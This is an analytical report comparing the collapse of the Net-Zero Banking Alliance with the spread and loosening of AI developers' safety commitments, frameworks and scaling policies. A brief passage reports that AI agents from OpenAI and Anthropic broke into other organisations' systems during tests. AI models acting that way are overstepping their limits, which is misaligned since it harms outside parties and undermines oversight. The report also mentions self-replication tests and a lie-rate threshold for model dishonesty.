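Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Later that month, Republican attorneys general sued the asset managers BlackRock and State Street, citing their membership of climate coalitions as evidence of illegal collusion against coal (TriplePundit, *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*). Banks began leaving the alliance within days.

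| Date | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 | Goldman Sachs, then Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, and finally JPMorgan Chase |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks: BMO, CIBC, National Bank, RBC, Scotiabank and TD |
| February 2025 | Macquarie, of Australia |
| March 2025 | Several Japanese banks, including Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG |
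| 15 April 2025 | Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, then Barclays and UBS |

Triodos left for the opposite reason to the other banks, in protest at the looser rules members had just approved, according to BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. Comparing the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) with its *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) shows how much the rules changed.

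| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No more than 1.5°C of warming | Well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5°C" |
| Force | Comply, or explain why not | Members "encouraged" to apply it |
| First interim target | 2030 or sooner | 2030, or five years ahead if that is later |
| Capital markets work | In targets by 1 November 2025, where data allow | Recommended, with no deadline |

Banks now signed a "Signatory Statement" instead of a "Commitment". JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already said in his 2024 letter to shareholders that his bank would use the word "commitment" much more sparingly. In the guidance, "shall" became "should" almost throughout. The main principles keep "shall" only in the rule that each bank must set its targets independently, which would be the most useful rule to the banks in defending against antitrust claims.

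Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that more than 120 banks were still members at that point. On 27 August the steering group asked them to vote on replacing membership with a published framework, and paused its other work (UNEP FI, 2025). The banks agreed, and the alliance shut down on 3 October, four weeks before the abandoned deadline for capital markets targets.

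### Three explanations for the collapse

Pressure from American politicians best explains the first departures. The first six banks to leave were the six that the attorneys general had been investigating since 2022. The most exposed firms therefore moved first, as expected in a common response rather than a cascade. Most of the later leavers, such as TD, MUFG, Barclays and UBS, also had large businesses in the United States. Insurance Journal (2025) also links the loss of members to American lawmakers' claims that membership broke antitrust law.

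But HSBC, Barclays and UBS faced that pressure too and stayed for eight or nine months after the election. European regulators and customers may have made them slower to react. Other euro-area banks with sizeable American operations, such as Santander and Deutsche Bank, appear to have stayed until the vote. Exposure to American politics was therefore not enough on its own to make a bank leave, or at least not to make it leave quickly.

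The delay fits better with the idea that each exit made the next one easier. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. This statement is not conclusive, because a company may find it easier to say this than to admit that it fears American politicians. National Bank's exit also supports the idea, since it has much less business in the United States than TD or BMO but left in the same month.

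Exits can influence the remaining members by making it less embarrassing to leave and by weakening the reason to stay, because a forum for global banks is less useful without the largest ones. Barclays described the second effect. Most members never left individually. After a few critical members did, the rest voted to close the alliance, so none of them had to announce a withdrawal. In the industry of ten, by contrast, the founder's departure leads the other firms to abandon the pledge one at a time.

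The third explanation is cost. The alliance's chair told Reuters that the alliance had changed its rules to reflect the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). The capital markets deadline was also approaching, and it would have affected Wall Street firms more than ordinary lenders. However, the best study of members' lending found that they had changed almost nothing, and the alliance had no real penalty for falling short. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also left after the alliance loosened its rules in April, which suggests that cost was not the main problem.

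The burden may have been mostly in the future, however. A 2030 target is easy to announce in 2022, but if a bank's clients are not cutting their emissions, the bank gets closer each year to publicly missing it. The bank would then have little reason to resist when politicians told it to leave the alliance.

Most plausibly, American political pressure started the departures, the loss of the largest banks weakened the others' reasons to stay, and the prospect of missing targets left few banks wanting to resist. The dates alone cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the big American banks would be expected to leave first under all three explanations. They were the most exposed to the political pressure, the most closely watched by other banks and among the most affected by the new capital markets rule.

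### Did the banks keep their own targets?

The Canadian banks said they would continue their climate work outside the alliance, according to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*, and Barclays said it still aimed for net zero by 2050. Such statements were easy to make. Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* describes a 2026 assessment of the world's largest banks by a research centre at the London School of Economics, which found that many still had targets for power, cars, steel, and oil and gas. But net-zero commitments had declined more than anything else the centre measured, and RBC, Scotiabank and Wells Fargo had withdrawn their sector targets.

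Wells Fargo said in February 2025 that its goals had depended on public policy, technology and consumer behaviour, and that the necessary conditions had not come about. It was arguing that the duty to help cut emissions did not apply in these circumstances, without denying that banks have such a duty. This is an application dispute, but it leaves the duty with little content.

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their refusals to finance certain coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case reviews, according to a report by campaign groups that Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026) summarises. The reviews set no stated limit on exceptions, so this change looks more like erosion than modification. The campaigners also found that the largest banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, 8% more than the year before. The alliance existed for nine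 months of that year, so its closure cannot explain much of the rise.

By contrast, Husing, Moraes and Macfarland, analysts at S&P Global, found in a broader sample that the share of financial institutions with net-zero targets for their portfolios rose from 15% in 2023 to 22% in 2025. Their sample extends well beyond the largest banks, so smaller institutions may have been adopting targets while the largest withdrew. European firms led in both assessments, partly because European Union rules require them to disclose financed emissions. The standard seems to have weakened badly in North America but survived in Europe, where it no longer depends only on voluntary pledges.

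### What carries over to other industries

This case is partly specific to banks, because their financed emissions depend on what their clients do, whereas a paint maker can decide on its own to stop using a solvent. A bank can therefore blame a missed target on the real economy, which is harder for a firm whose pledge covers only its own products.

Other joint pledges face the same legal problem, because opponents can cite a shared text as evidence of collusion. The alliance had non-binding rules that directed banks to act independently, but these did not protect it. Competitors who jointly promise to withhold a product could face a stronger accusation of collusion, at least in countries where officials want to make it.

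The number of signatories was a poor guide to the pledge's effect and stability. In early 2024, the alliance's members held over 40% of the world's banking assets and were about to vote for stricter rules. The loan records and the American banks' threats to leave in 2022 would have been better guides.

One collapse cannot show how often joint pledges fail, or whether this one would have survived a different election. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, the equivalent group for asset managers, also suspended its activities in 2025, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). But it adds little independent evidence, because the two groups faced the same opponents in the same months. A pledge that lost its largest members without outside opposition would be much better evidence of whether departures alone can cause a collapse.

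## How safety pledges spread among AI developers

AI developers made their first joint safety pledge in July 2023. As with the banks' climate pledge, an outside body gathered the signatures, in this case the White House. President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI there on 21 July, and his administration announced in a fact sheet that it had "secured" voluntary commitments from the seven companies. The fact sheet also appears in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May, Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibilities.

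Eight more companies signed the commitments on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

### What the companies promised at the White House

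The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* sets out eight promises. The companies would red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them do something harmful, and share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals these can run the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. They would also research risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

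The promises that mentioned particular models covered only new and stronger ones. In July, the threshold was a model more powerful than any company had yet released, so a developer could have matched OpenAI's GPT-4 without having to test its model. For the September signatories, the administration changed the threshold to a model more powerful than the company's own best. Without that change, many of the promises would hardly have applied to a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce.

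The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the administration called it a bridge to government action. A company might have signed because it accepted the standard, or because it hoped a voluntary promise would delay or soften a law. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the pledge would help or block regulation.

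The companies also had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A developer could find that its model helped people build weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking its pledge.

### Where safety frameworks came from

ARC Evals, a small non-profit research group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, was already working on that gap. It wanted developers to decide in advance what they would do if a test went badly. Its *Responsible scaling practices* describes a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer states what level of ability its current protections can handle. If a model might exceed that level, the developer stops deploying it, or stops building stronger models, until the protections improve.

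Anthropic (2023) developed the first responsible scaling policy with ARC Evals and published it on 19 September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with formalising the structure as "if-then commitments", which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky argued that people could agree on such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger was close. This probably helped the idea spread, because a manager who thought the danger remote could sign without expecting to need the safeguards soon. However, the same manager might be less willing to comply if the danger arrived.

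The early argument over responsible scaling policies took place largely on internet forums for people who worry about AI. A topic page on one of them, elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists supportive posts by Karnofsky, by Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, and by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. It also lists a critical post with "Risk Management Done Wrong" in its title. In November 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his company's policy to a more powerful audience at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

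OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both may have been copying Anthropic, but shared advice and hiring could also explain the similarities. ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that it had been consulting several parties about this kind of policy, and companies that took advice from the same people and hired from the same small profession could write similar documents without much imitation.

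### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared those three documents and found the same basic parts in each. By the 2025 edition, there were twelve frameworks to compare.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
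| Full elicitation | How tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Security of weights | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Safeguards on use | How it will stop users misusing the model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Who checks that it follows the framework | 12 |
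| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

The dangerous abilities that appear most often in developers' safety pledges are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Some developers also test whether a model could copy itself to other computers or manipulate people on a large scale.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a capability threshold called CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one of these weapons.

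Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. These trials measure how much a model helps novices with a task beyond what they could do with other tools. Anthropic also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

Anthropic introduced the safeguard with its next major model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the company activated a set of protections called ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. These protections made the model's weights harder to steal and the model harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

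In this case doubt alone triggered the safeguards, as it should under a cautious policy. But the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could still launch the model. A company faces a harder choice if a model crosses a capability threshold before the matching safeguards exist, because keeping its promise then means giving up sales. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and a word such as "significantly" left it considerable discretion.

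Other companies set similar thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risks covers help to novices with a basic technical background, and Microsoft's covers help to people with a medium level of skill, such as those with a science education. The resemblance suggests a shared source, although the details differ. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

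### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

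In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would state the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and what the company would do if a model reached it. The companies also repeated nearly all the White House promises, which had been new undertakings ten months earlier, as "current best practices".

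The strongest promise is that a company that cannot reduce a model's risks below its stated limits commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This comes close to meeting Jurkovich's test for a norm, because it specifies an actor and a behaviour. It is weaker on her requirement that others be able to tell who has broken the rule. Each company sets its own limits, so two companies could build equally dangerous models and only one of them would have to stop.

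The companies also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explained any changes publicly. A company that raises its limit before a model reaches it, and gives its reasons, may therefore have broken nothing in the text. The Seoul pledge is joint in form, since everyone signed the same document, but its most important terms are unilateral. (Anthropic rewrote its own promise to pause in February 2026.)

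### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed just before the Paris summit in February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. They were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

| Date | Signatories | Published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the Seoul summit, May 2024 | None | 3 |
| Around the Paris deadline, February 2025 | 20 | 11 |
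| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

The figure for the deadline comes from an early version of METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed seven signatories without a framework. METR also did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves eleven signatories with frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one.

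Nvidia became the twelfth signatory to produce a framework for severe risks, and METR (2025) included it in a comparison that March. The total was still twelve in December, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also puts the number at twelve. The eight signatories still without a framework were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

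Zhang and colleagues still used the December count in a paper for a conference in June 2026. The current version of METR's list, *Published company policies*, records several new editions of Anthropic's policy in 2026 but gives no total. A newer count would also not be directly comparable, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and some companies would be publishing theirs to comply with that law.

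A published framework may also fall short of what the company promised in Seoul. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI set no conditions for halting development, and Magic, Cohere and Nvidia set none for halting deployment. Only six of the twelve companies set conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading, only six of the twenty signatories had written the central promise into a framework.

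Missing the deadline had few consequences for the others. Zhang and colleagues say that the eight failed to honour their commitment, but METR writes only that companies have "not yet" published. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit, so it does not record who met the deadline. If blame is the best evidence of a norm, the norm of publishing a framework was weak among companies that had not already published one.

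### A Chinese version of the pledge

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. None of the three Chinese companies that eventually signed had published a framework by December 2025.

Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by a government ministry led the initiative. The signatories promised red-teaming, safety assessments before release and openness about what their models could do. Some of the wording matches the Seoul text so closely that Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it.

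The Chinese text has no provision for companies to set limits on risk or to state what they will do if a model exceeds them. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show its support for AI after a crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text covers data security and open-source models, in which Chinese developers are especially strong, in more detail than the Seoul text. This is a good example of what Acharya calls localization, because Chinese institutions adopted a foreign idea, gave it a local origin and left out the part that fitted least well.

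The gap has narrowed a little since. In July 2025 a new version included a provision on assessing the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not released the results. If so, it is doing some of what the Seoul signatories promised, although it did not sign and outsiders cannot check. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

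### A tipping point or a deadline?

The early history fits the emergence stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model well. ARC Evals and Karnofsky were norm entrepreneurs in the usual sense, outsiders with an idea and no power to impose it. Anthropic was one too, but it adopted the practice first and then recommended it to others, as Shell and BASF did with sustainability reporting. ARC Evals, Karnofsky and Anthropic worked from a non-profit, a company and a few forums until governments gave them a larger platform. The idea went from Anthropic's policy to an international text in eight months.

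The evidence for a cascade is much weaker. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and then sixteen promised on a single day to publish one. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all just released theirs. One more company published a framework after the deadline, and no others did for the rest of 2025. In a cascade, each new framework should have put more pressure on the companies without one.

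All twelve companies that had published safety policies had also signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic published theirs before signing, so they did not need the pledge to prompt them. The other eight published only after signing. A norm cascade should eventually lead companies that have not signed to copy their rivals, but METR's list included no such company.

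Twelve of twenty is also well above the one-third figure that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested for a tipping point, yet the remaining eight did not follow. This is only a rough test, because the twenty had volunteered and do not represent all developers. Still, governments and their deadlines explain the numbers better than a tipping point does. Rivals may have influenced the decision to sign, since a company has less to fear from signing when it knows its competitors will sign too.

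The critical actors are the developers whose models are powerful enough to undermine everyone else's safeguards. If one of them releases a model that helps novices make weapons, the other developers' precautions achieve little, especially if anyone can download the weights. By February 2025 the leading American developers had all published some form of safety policy. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Singer already placed close to the frontier, had not signed the Seoul commitments.

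### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme, and gave each company one point for every indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

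The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. That figure overstates their consistency, because companies earned about half the points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
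| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% or 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
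| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Palantir and Scale AI each have two scores because the study's text and its detailed table give different figures, and only the higher ones match the reported average.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them launched days after the first White House announcement. Membership may have helped, since the Forum's reports are partly meant to help companies meet such commitments, but large developers may simply have more staff to write public documents.

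| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The two figures for weight security again differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

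The score for marking content is high partly because companies that did not make models producing sound or images got full credit. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, despite Apple's zero. The scoring was inconsistent, because companies that largely did not develop models could still get zero for failing to show how they protected model weights.

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure rather than practice. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A zero for weight security could mean that a company protected its model weights poorly or that it did not disclose how it protected them. The score therefore cannot establish policy–practice decoupling, although it shows how little outsiders could verify.

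The researchers were also sometimes generous in awarding points. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. On other points the researchers rejected a company's own reading of a commitment. Meta said that it had shared information by publishing details of its models, and Salesforce cited a reward programme that did not clearly cover AI. Both companies had accepted the commitments, so these disputes were about how to apply them.

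The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with developers that never signed, and their automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures. A company that had rewarded people for finding flaws since that spring would earn the same point as one that started because of its White House pledge.

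## How AI developers loosened and renewed their pledges

The Seoul commitments let companies change their safety frameworks as long as they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published the first three frameworks, have all rewritten them. By early 2026 each had made some of its promises depend on what its rivals did, and Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. Later that year, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, both companies promised to let outsiders check their work.

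### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was no higher than "medium", regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI changed this in April 2025, when it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

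OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Because the exception has stated limits, it looks more like a modification of the old promise than erosion.

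But these limits may not restrain the company much. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the third becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. If a competitor has already released a model that helps novices make weapons, a second such model probably adds less danger than the first. Suppose five developers adopt this clause and one of them releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The other four could then lower their safeguards to just above that level. This clause gives a firm the highest possible staying threshold, because a single rival's departure can release it from its promise.

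Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. Critics had some reason to worry about how OpenAI would use its new freedom, because the update, as The Decoder noted, came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

The same update removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures replace the tracking but apply mostly after release, whereas a bad result under the old framework could have stopped a release.

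Other developers had already taken rivals into account in their frameworks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, from the same month, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a Meta model would no longer qualify once a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

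Some of these clauses may be copies of others, but developers facing the same competition would probably have written similar ones anyway.

### Late and missing documents

In 2025, several companies also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, only weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without an equivalent report, arguing that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

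Both disputes were about how the norm applied, because neither company denied that a finished frontier model needs a report. OpenAI's excuse was more plausible than Google's, because OpenAI already had stronger models, whereas the public could use Google's experimental version. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but took until August. It also released its Grok 4 model in July and published the model card six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for this, and one called the omission reckless. As employees of competitors, they had something to gain by saying so. But they were also inviting people to look at their own employers' record, which makes their blame better evidence of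 a norm than a campaign group's would be.

xAI's final framework shows how a promise can be precise and still ask for little. The company set a numerical limit for dishonesty, measured by a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model passes if it lies less than half the time.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an unusually strong promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic retained that commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024.

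Anthropic made smaller changes first. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security part of ASL-3, its stronger set of protections, so that it no longer had to guard its model weights against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that novices seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by jailbreaking a model than through an employee's theft. This modification had a clear limit and a published reason. The timing weakens the case for the change, though, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month, soon after making it easier to meet.

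The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed much more.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for stronger models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the industry, with a separate plan for Anthropic |
| Plans for improving safety | Mostly requirements | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
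| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because risk is hard to measure. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing does not show that a model is dangerous either, and stronger models are available by the time a longer laboratory study is finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It now thinks such uncertain results make a weak case for action, especially when politicians care more about competitiveness and growth.

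Some of the safeguards were also more than one company could achieve alone. RAND, a research institute cited by Anthropic, says its highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the rule.

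### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The next level covers models that could help expert teams make weapons that could kill far more people than past catastrophes did. Anthropic recommends that the industry guard these models with protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it promises that its own will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of misuse.

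An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay, which cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

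The second promise will rarely apply if evidence is scarce. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence of good safeguards at each of four relevant competitors, it would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

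Anthropic has largely replaced its promise to stop with promises to publish and explain. The change is also a limited validity dispute, because Anthropic still holds that frontier developers as a group ought to meet the higher standard but denies that it binds a developer acting alone. The governments that left the mine-ban treaty argued similarly. To its credit, Anthropic has stated the conditions under which it would return to the old pledge.

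Chris Painter of METR warned in TIME that without a sharp trigger, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. As Anthropic says, nobody could tell exactly when a model had crossed the old trigger. But in 2025 Anthropic responded to that doubt by activating its safeguards early, so ambiguity alone did not make the trigger useless.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's claim that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If its example was that influential, its retreat might encourage others to retreat too. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that its competitors had not promised to pause, so their lack of restraint was hardly new in 2026. The difference was that the company was now closer to the levels at which keeping its promise would be expensive.

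The disagreement depends largely on what one company could achieve by pausing alone. Anthropic assumes that its rivals would carry on as before. But a company seldom gives up revenue without a reason, so a pause might alarm governments, investors and other developers' staff enough to change what the rivals do. Nobody can settle this by reasoning alone, and a company that paused without changing its rivals' plans would have lost its position for little gain.

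Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision keeps a policy accurate but makes it hard for outsiders to know which promise was in force when something went wrong.

### "Moving the goalposts"

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which graded no leading developer above a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

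For the 2025 editions, a panel of independent experts graded companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades depend on what companies disclose, as well as on how strict the graders are. The highest grade in both editions was also a C+. Either other improvements made up for the weaker commitments, or letter grades are too coarse to reflect them.

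The institute is not neutral, because it organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute's phrase also covers several different kinds of change.

| Change | Company's reason | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind makes some protections depend on others (February 2025) | They work only if widely adopted | Modification |
| OpenAI adds its rival clause (April 2025) | A rival's release could change the risks | Modification |
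| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (April 2025) | Other policies cover it | Replacement |
| Google and OpenAI release models without reports (March and April 2025) | Experimental, or not a frontier model | Application dispute |
| Anthropic excludes insiders from ASL-3 (May 2025) | They add little to the risk | Modification |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | One company cannot do this alone | Replacement, with a limited validity dispute |

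xAI's missed deadline fits none of the four types, because it was simply a broken promise. Meta's "uniquely" was in its framework from the start, so it is a loophole and not a change.

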